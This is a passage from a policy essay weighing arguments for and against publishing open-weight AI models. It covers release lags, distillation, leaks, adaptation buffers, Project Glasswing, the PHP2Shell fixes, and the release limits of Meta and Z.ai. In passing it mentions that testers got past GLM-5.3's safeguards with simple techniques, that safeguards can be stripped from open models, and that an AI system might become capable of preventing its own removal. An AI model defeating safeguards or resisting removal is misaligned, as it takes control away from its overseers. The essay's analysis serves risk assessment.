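A delay is worth having if the model's harm exceeds its benefit, and the number of months affects only the size of the gain or loss. Pointing out that restriction would delay a model by "only" six months therefore gives no reason for or against restricting it. One month's delay of a very dangerous model, in the last column, is worth more than twice as much as six months' delay of the moderately dangerous one.

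The futility argument is fully correct only in the bottom row, where an equally capable open model appears at once. In the rows above it, the shrinking lag reduces the value of a delay while the growing harm increases it. If the lag halves with each era, as Cloutier and colleagues think, the amount by which harm exceeds benefit has to double for a delay to keep its value. That could easily happen with hacking or biology, where one more skill can make a previously useless model useful to an attacker.

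The formula leaves out the cost of enforcing a delay. If a licensing system cost 30 units to set up and run, it would be worth having for a gain of 42 but not for a gain of 7. When the lag is short, restriction can therefore cost more than it gains, even if it still does some good. The formula also leaves out what defenders do with the extra months, which could make a delay worth much more.

"Months gained" is also easy to overestimate, because it runs only until somebody else publishes an equal model, which is usually sooner than the lag behind the frontier would suggest. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private in July, attackers would have waited only weeks for GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking. The leading open developers would gain much more time if they all waited. Like the argument from marginal risk, the futility argument therefore works better as a defence of one company's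 decision to publish than as an objection to a rule that covers them all.

### Who would publish instead

The argument that "someone else will release it" is weaker than the number of AI developers suggests, because few of them can train a model near the frontier and fewer still release the weights. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The best open models are mostly Chinese.

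Developers also change their minds about releasing their models' weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has lately shown signs of moving toward them. Meta has gone back and forth. The supply of strong open models depends on business plans at perhaps a dozen companies, so it's less certain to continue than the fall in the cost of computing.

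Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how far open models would lag if one country's developers stopped publishing them. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag would have stayed the same if only American developers had stopped, but grown by 84 days if only Chinese developers had. These figures measure general ability, and those for hacking could differ. Still, they suggest that a purely American restriction on open weights would be nearly as futile as its critics say, at least while Chinese developers stay ahead and keep publishing.

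### Distillation and chips

Open developers keep up with much richer rivals, and whether anyone could slow them down depends partly on how they do it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

A poorer laboratory could try to make up for this with better ideas. Epoch AI doubts that this works, since richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. A poorer laboratory could also copy others' work. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But richer laboratories can copy too, particularly from rivals that publish their work.

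Distillation helps poorer laboratories most, because they learn from models that somebody else paid to develop. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it lets a laboratory get close to frontier performance with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it. Distillation can require relatively little data. Researchers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. However, smaller models retain less of the original model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while distilled versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8% respectively.

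According to Epoch AI, someone who wants only a narrow skill can save much more. This matters for misuse because a model that is good at hacking and mediocre at everything else would suit many criminals.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so closed developers can limit it by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have done so much worse at hacking than on general tests because it relied on distillation. If so, the measures that keep dangerous answers from ordinary users also slow the spread of hacking skill to open models. However, *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, predicts that enforcement will make distillation slower and more expensive but won't stop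 government-backed laboratories.

Chips are harder to copy than a model's answers. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Chinese developers built all their leading open models after that, so the controls didn't prevent strong open models, but they may have kept China's lag behind American AI from shrinking. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, although Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, and China may eventually make good enough chips of its own.

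Better AI could also lengthen the lag, which would weaken the second premise. Frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, and Epoch AI expects this to matter much more within a few years.

These measures all act before anybody publishes the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The two measures Amodei recommended, on chips and distillation, can slow the development of future models but can't affect those already released.

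### Leaks and theft

Weights can also become public against their developer's wishes. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and somebody posted them online within about a week. A developer that sends its weights to many outsiders should expect a similar leak, which is a reason to give trusted users access through an interface instead.

A large model's size doesn't protect it much from theft. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from its servers to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take two weeks, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing it.

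A foreign government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give everyone else the same advantage. Unlike a leak, such a theft can therefore ruin a plan to stay ahead of a rival state without giving ordinary criminals access to the model.

The risk of leaks is a stronger argument against trying to restrict a model for years than against trying to delay its spread for a few months. Suppose, using invented figures, that six companies have a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that at least one leaks it is 14% over six months, 26% over a year and 79% over five years. With those odds, a government could reasonably plan on six months of secrecy but would be foolish to rely on five years.

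### What Beijing might decide

Whether others will publish weights depends heavily on the Chinese government. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider those models an unacceptable risk.

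Many people took a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as an endorsement of open weights, because he called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster thinks they misread it. Xi's next point was about risk, security and keeping AI under control, and Webster believes the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

China currently gains a good deal from open release. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world, attracts investors and staff to young companies, and undercuts the expensive services of American ones. The shortage of chips also makes open release more attractive, because a company that can't serve many users while it trains its next model loses less by letting others run the current one. American chip controls may therefore slow the development of Chinese models and make their developers more willing to publish them.

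Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would turn the Chinese government against open releases, since it already watches the country's internet closely and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could. More capable models make such attacks more likely, which makes it less certain that China will keep publishing. The government has not committed itself to continued releases, so supporters of openness who take them for granted are relying on a prediction about what it will do.

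### Lasting control and a temporary delay

The best defence of the third premise is a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on measuring marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and hostile states can match the most advanced models within months.

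A government that insisted on keeping a dangerous capability scarce would therefore need more and more power. It would have to restrict open weights, then restrict access to capable closed models, and then license new releases. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether it would also restrict the movement of researchers between countries. They add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat these controls and leave a society that had relied on them badly prepared.

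They also point to the American government's attempts to control encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. The government limited exports, proposed compulsory back doors and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

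The falling cost of a fixed capability supports the argument that restriction is futile. In the earlier example, the cost of matching a $100 million model fell to about $170,000 in five years. A government could watch everyone able to spend $100 million, but watching everyone able to spend $170,000 would mean supervising ordinary companies and university departments.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is less convincing about the frontier. Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for a company that wants to train the world's strongest model, and Toner notes that training it may take hundreds of thousands of them. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest measure, though they consider them far less effective at preventing wide access to dangerous capabilities.

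Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability takes much less power than controlling it permanently. When a developer's model first reaches a named dangerous capability, a rule could require the developer to wait six months before publishing the weights. The rule would apply to only a few large companies at a time, and it would stop applying to each capability before training became cheap enough for the capability to spread widely, so enforcing it would not require inspecting people's laptops. To gain much time, the rule would need to cover the leading Chinese developers as well as American ones.

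Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They write that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time to prepare. They object mainly to treating restriction as the chief defence. They also ask anyone who proposes strong measures to say where they would end, because otherwise the demands are likely to grow with each new model.

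A proposal for a delay can address that by specifying the capability, the developers it covers and the date it expires. The date would need protection because each new model will look more dangerous than the last, and officials will be tempted to extend the delay. A government that renewed a six-month delay ten times would have created the lasting control that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about, and by then many more people could afford to reproduce the capability it was trying to contain.

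## The argument that society will adapt

Open weights would be less worrying if people were ready for each dangerous capability by the time anyone could download it. Many supporters of openness expect society to adapt to AI as it did to the printing press, the telephone and television, each of which had critics who predicted disaster. Whether they are right depends on how fast society adapts compared with how fast models improve.

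### Gradual exposure and the adaptation buffer

People who say that society will adapt may be making either of two claims. One, gradual exposure, is that early open releases teach society to cope while models are still weak, which is a reason to publish each model soon. The other is Toner's claim that the lag before an open release is an adaptation buffer that defenders should use to prepare, which is a reason to wait a while before publishing.

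The case for gradual exposure goes like this:

1. Weak models cause harms that society can survive.
2. Those harms resemble the ones that stronger models will cause later.
3. People respond to them by building defences.
4. Early releases therefore leave society better prepared than years of secrecy followed by the sudden arrival of a very strong model.

The podcast host Nathan Labenz makes a version of this argument in *Helen Toner*, an interview with Toner on The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks OpenAI was right to launch a series of products, because people could see what each was good at and get used to it. But those products were closed, and an office worker can learn to distrust a well-written email from a stranger whether or not any model's weights are public. Open release adds experience of what people do with a model once its safeguards are gone.

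That experience doesn't reliably produce a defence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) already listed AI-generated images of child abuse among the harms that open models had caused, and Casper and colleagues' finding on such images shows that the problem persisted even though society had plenty of exposure to it.

Experience with older technologies is a similar reason for caution. Societies do adapt, but often slowly, and usually because somebody plans and pays for it. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose and later fell, but Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall to speed limits and safety campaigns, and only part to people taking more care. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its danger was widely understood.

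Toner argues that governments and companies can prepare for specific dangers, because a closed frontier model shows what criminals will soon be able to do with an open one. For hacking, this could mean helping the operators of power grids and water systems change their security practices, building defensive tools with the best models available, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, it could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Toner gives these measures, many of which don't involve AI, as examples and leaves the actual list to specialists.

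The two claims can both be right about different models. A developer could publish a weak model immediately and hold back the first one that can attack a company by itself. But Toner values the buffer that exists at present because the strongest models stay private and open equivalents follow after a lag. Publishing a frontier model immediately would remove that buffer, so Toner's argument doesn't support it.

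### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI model to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to further damage. Refusal training and restrictions on open weights act at the first two stages. Adaptation means reducing the damage at the last three stages, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

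Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The criminal hopes to get into the company's systems, steal secret designs and sell them to a foreign government.

- *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the state can make punishment more likely.
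- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails, install software that flags them, and require a second employee's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after a successful theft. The company can keep some false designs on its servers, so the buyer does not know which ones to trust. The government can also discourage engineers from working for the buyer, who may need their unwritten knowledge to make sense of the documents.

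Measures that reduce the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success multiply one another's effect. In an invented example, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $10 million. Halving all three reduces the loss to $1.25 million, an eighth of the original. Modest measures can therefore greatly reduce losses when combined. But a better model could cancel that reduction if it let criminals make eight times as many attempts, which would bring the loss back to $10 million.

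Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a way to make openness safer. Without it, the main way to prevent unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict them. They also recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages, to give society more time to adapt. Their argument therefore supports open release after defences are in place, but does not guarantee that they will be in place when somebody publishes the weights.

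### The timing condition

Whether the defences will be ready in time comes down to a simple condition:

*warning time + open–closed lag ≥ time the defence takes*

Warning time runs from when people can clearly forecast a capability to its first demonstration in a closed model. The lag runs from that demonstration to the release of an open model with the same capability. In 2025 Toner thought people could already clearly forecast that models would be able to help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had written that its own models were close to being able to do so. Toner's two ways of getting more time are better forecasting, which lengthens the warning time, and a later open release, which lengthens the lag.

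The table applies the condition to three defences, using a lag of five months, which is within the range AISI measured for hacking. The lag in biology could differ.

| Defence | Time it takes | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing one serious flaw in open-source software | Two weeks on average | None |
| Overhauling the security of infrastructure | Three years (an assumption) | 31 months |
| Developing and authorising a vaccine | Eleven months for covid-19 | Six months |

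The figure for software comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the programme that gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. People who discover a flaw conventionally keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users can install the fix. Two weeks of work plus 45 days of waiting is about two months, so a five-month buffer is ample for a single flaw.

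Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how long infrastructure providers would need to overhaul their software, so three years is only a placeholder. In The Cognitive Revolution, Toner says the United States may have thousands of these providers, with very old software and a complicated split between office computers and the machines that run the plant. A disaffected teenager could use a new model for an attack long before those providers had checked their code. Even if the overhaul took only one year, the lag between closed and open-weight models would alone cover less than half of it.

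Vaccines fit the condition less well. Scientists can start early on a vaccine against a known virus, but they can't design one for a virus that an attacker has not yet made. For that threat, the eleven months would begin only after the attack. Defenders can still use the buffer to shorten the response, for example by building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

The consequences of missing the deadline also vary by field. If a software company finishes its repairs a month after an equally capable open model comes out, its customers are exposed for that month, but the repairs are still useful afterwards.

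### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, is the clearest case so far of a developer deliberately using the buffer. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 bugs rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June.

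Organisations with their own engineers acted quickly on the vulnerabilities they found. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of fixes.

Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but judged only 1,094 to be as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

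Anthropic said in May that it expected many more fixes soon because maintainers were still early in the 90-day period. By October, this explained much less of the backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws after six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, roughly 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years even if the model found nothing more.

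*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record at the start of November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

The 217 recorded fixes don't show that defenders had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Glasswing found. Most of the findings were still waiting for a person to check them, so software maintainers could hardly have fixed them. The German website KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that the public record leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic says it probably also misses some open-source repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them. The true number of fixes is therefore higher, perhaps much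 higher, but outsiders can't calculate it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was sceptical from early on. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If that is right, the buffer was smaller than it seemed, since attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with publicly sold models. Anthropic accepts that such models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

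This buffer ended after about five months, when GLM-5.3 arrived. Well-staffed companies had time to repair much of their own software, but volunteers did not have time to deal with the findings that had reached them, and more findings were still waiting for review.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw appeared when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

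The developers had known about that flaw since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains why they had not fixed it. Every available fix risked breaking existing software, slowing servers or forcing changes to many add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

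AI changed that. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported on 11 August that attackers could exploit both flaws. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The PHP Foundation made the work its top security priority, and the fix, which two years of argument had not produced, came out 71 days after Calif's report.

The secrecy held only partly. Rumours spread two days before the release, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and the software company Chainguard sent out the fix early, which let attackers study it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the release, and describes mass activity soon after the release. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reported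 nine days later that the expected wave of hacked websites had not come. The largest hosting companies had received the fix in advance, the flaws were hard to exploit, and Whittaker thinks luck also played a part.

The timing condition was only partly met. Mythos Preview was announced about four months before Calif's report and more than six months before the fix. The weights of GLM-5.3 were public for at least the last few weeks before the fix, so anyone with enough chips could have used it to search PHP for flaws. There is no public evidence that anyone found the flaws that way, but several teams of defenders had found them independently, so an attacker might have too.

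A fix also protects a system only once it is installed. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive it. Of 5.1 million internet addresses identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 reported versions so old that the project no longer updates them. A longer buffer would not protect servers whose owners never install updates. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

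Some preparation had begun before the crisis. In May The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded team to improve the security of open-source PHP software. But a week before the emergency release, Daubois (2026) wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors was still responsible for the core language. Whittaker adds that bug reports were increasing while the number of contributors stayed about the same. Paying a few more developers would probably have been an inexpensive way to use the buffer.

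### Larger jumps, overlapping buffers and harms that allow no second try

Model capabilities can increase in larger jumps, as they did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which affects both sides of the timing condition. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It also helped Mozilla fix 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions of Firefox earlier.

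Someone extrapolating from earlier models would have expected those abilities later, so the jump gave defenders less warning. Defence also took longer, because maintainers received many reports at once instead of a gradually rising number. Jumps are even worse for gradual exposure, which depends on each model being good practice for the next. A few months of handling Opus 4.6's findings did not prepare volunteers for ten times as many.

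Several buffers can also run at once. Suppose a team needs four months to prepare for one new capability, and three such capabilities will each reach open models in six months. The team finishes the first defence after four months, the second after eight and the third after twelve. It could have built any one of them in time, but two are late because the same people have to build all three. Hiring helps, but few people can repair the core of a language like PHP, and training more may take longer than the buffer lasts.

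Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. A minister facing AI-assisted hacking, a new biological risk and sudden unemployment in the same year can't give any of them full attention. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms become harder to reverse if nobody deals with them early. Their example is mass job losses, which could cause so much instability that governments would struggle to respond.

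The third strain on the argument comes from harms so large that society can't learn from a first failure. Road safety improved because engineers and lawmakers learned from many separate accidents, and a hospital whose computers are down for a day can recover and fix the weakness. But if somebody released an engineered virus that killed millions of people, any lesson would come too late to save them. Gradual exposure is no defence against such an attack. An adaptation buffer can still help, but only if the defence works before the first attempt, so somebody has to pay for it based on a forecast.

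### Toner's limits

Toner does not promise that adaptation will work. If several new forms of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, Toner would not "particularly like our chances". The approach could fail against even a single threat if the buffer were very short or the defence very hard to build.

Toner worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models whose weights are already public much better at hacking. The lag for the new skill would then be zero, because everyone would already have the weights.

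Toner also excludes loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's interests. People have long dealt with criminals using new tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one form of the problem, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. They suggest restricting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human oversight and removing AI systems that make bad decisions. Those measures could work while people are still able to remove the systems, but they offer little against a system capable enough to prevent its own removal. Supporters of openness need a different answer to that danger.

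### Whether AI can speed up the defence

One reply is that better AI also speeds up defence. If a model can write and test a repair in minutes, a buffer of a few months might be plenty. Good evidence supports part of this argument. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. That model was on general sale and weaker than Mythos Preview.

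In The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz also mentions work on using language models for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. If that became cheap, programmers could remove whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. Bernardi and colleagues propose that defenders use the strongest closed models while attackers have only weaker ones. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases.

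However, AI speeds up some parts of the defence much more than others. Anthropic attributes the 2,100 repairs largely to companies fixing their own code. An open-source maintainer usually has to read a stranger's report, check it and agree on a change with others. Better reports would save maintainers some time, but the quality of the reports is disputed. Anthropic counts 94.2% of checked findings as real, up from 90.8%, while VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still considered repair the main obstacle in October, when Anthropic opened its security models to more defenders.

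The PHP flaw shows how much time can go on things other than programming. If writing the code had taken two of the ten weeks, a model that did it ten times faster would have cut the total to a little over eight. The other eight weeks would still have gone on choosing between bad options, testing and getting the fix to hosting companies. AI may also come to help with those steps, but it can't easily make the owner of an abandoned website install an update. Toner makes a similar point about water plants and power grids, whose operators need finished tools they can use without knowing much about AI.

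The adaptation argument is therefore strongest for software whose makers can repair and update it themselves, and it supports early access for defenders more than immediate publication. Faster defence shortens the delay needed before a release, but somebody has to check that the defence has been built. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks, and pairing this with investment in society's readiness. The test in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) is whether a model at a given level of capability is safe to publish under current conditions.

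Under such a rule, the release date would depend on the state of the defences, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish in May but acceptable in December. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, about as long as maintainers need to fix one serious flaw, but did not tie the delay to the state of the defences.

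## Where supporters of open weights set limits

Supporters of open weights have held models back several times, as Z.ai did with its two-week delay. Some, but not all, have also described a level of capability at which they would stop publishing. These limits help show which arguments supporters rely on, because someone who would stop at a certain level must think that an argument for openness fails there or that the harm exceeds the benefits.

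### Meta's retreat and partial return

In 2024, when Meta was publishing its strongest Llama models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He expected open models to give more people access to AI and keep a few companies from holding all the power.

A year later, Mark Zuckerberg was more guarded. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published on 30 July 2025, he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible. But he expected it to raise new safety concerns, and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. He did not say which ability would make a model too dangerous to publish.

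Meta's releases in 2026 give a better idea of what he meant:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Muse Spark | Private |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Public |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Private |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Private |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Public |

Meta cited safety when it declined to publish Muse Spark's weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. It had not ruled out publishing them later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, after making sure they added no new level of risk, but wanted to keep some pieces proprietary.

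Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay on the concentration of power that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" and that restricting the open ecosystem would be a mistake, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta published Muse Glimmer the same day and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

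Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's most advanced model by the time people could download it. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish the weights. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) then introduced the company's most capable models yet, which customers can use only through Meta's own services. Muse Spark Open followed three days later. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it is very probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training that lowered its score on a general index by about one point. He places it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so the release gave people little that they could not already download.

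Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). The article contrasts this with a recent podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two statements are compatible if "secret" means that outsiders can't use a model at all, since anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder. But Meta's policy has changed considerably since 2024, when the company published its best models.

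### Meta's written framework

Meta's formal safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is now in its second version and covers chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each, Meta works out how a catastrophe could happen and asks whether a model would contribute substantially to it. If so, Meta undertakes to develop or deploy the model only after putting safeguards in place and checking that they work.

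Testers first examine a version of the model without its safeguards. Two Meta executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to rate the risk as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". Meta then adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. Either executive can then approve the model, ask for more tests, or require stronger safeguards. If Meta later publishes the weights of a closed model, it must update its public report on the model's risks.

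This procedure is harder to apply to an open model, because users can remove the safeguards that reduced the risk. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release. This is much less reassuring if the model needed the extra training to meet them, and Meta did not say in the announcement whether it did. Meta also advises people to run the model with further guardrails, but a criminal would leave them out.

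Meta therefore has two limits. Under its written framework, it should hold back any model that is too dangerous, even if other developers have similar models. In practice, it also holds back its best model, and Wang did not say that Muse Wonder had failed any of the framework's tests.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai did publish its best model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would release the weights only after two weeks of further testing and stronger controls.

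Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, but did worse than both at exploiting them.

On the same day, Z.ai opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found in real software. Z.ai rated over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, and others were in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also invited maintainers of open-source projects to have a GLM model scan their code. It argued that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open targets.

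Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners try the model in settings that Z.ai controlled, then opened wider access through an interface. It published the weights about two weeks after the announcement, when it had finished its safety tests. Lambert dates the release to 18 August, which may be when the wider access began.

The partners gained a short head start, and people who could fix some of the flaws learned about them. But the delay lasted less than a sixth of the usual 90 days for repairing a flaw. The stronger controls probably achieved less than the head start. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the published model, and Anthropic's staff later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

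Z.ai also fixed the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected to release the weights regardless of what the tests found. A developer with a real limit would have to be willing to miss its planned release date.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai later helped to write a more general policy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote for developers whose open models approach or match the frontier in dangerous skills. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and three for Z.ai. They ask developers to judge a release by four factors:

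- *Deployment environment* is where people run the model and under what supervision. A closed developer can set the same rules for all its users, but the users of an open model may be anywhere and under no supervision at all.
- *Threat source* is who or what could cause the harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer.
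- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do. For an open model, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by further training.
- *Societal resilience* is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA check what their customers order.

A release is too risky when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb.

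This rule explains why Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open models. They give no figures of their own, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people a year try to commit a certain crime with a model's help, and that society can cope with 100 successes. If a closed developer's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the model reaches the limit when 10% of the remaining 1,000 attempts succeed. An open model without safeguards reaches it when 1% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. If the lack of monitoring attracts another 10,000 attackers, the threshold falls to 0.5%. If better defences let society cope with 200 successes, each of these thresholds would double.

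They add that not every attacker needs expertise, because one expert team can strip out a model's safeguards and post the result for beginners to download. A developer who publishes weights cannot give security researchers access while denying it to criminals.

Developers then place each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified for harm | Publish the weights |
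| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, or give access to approved users |
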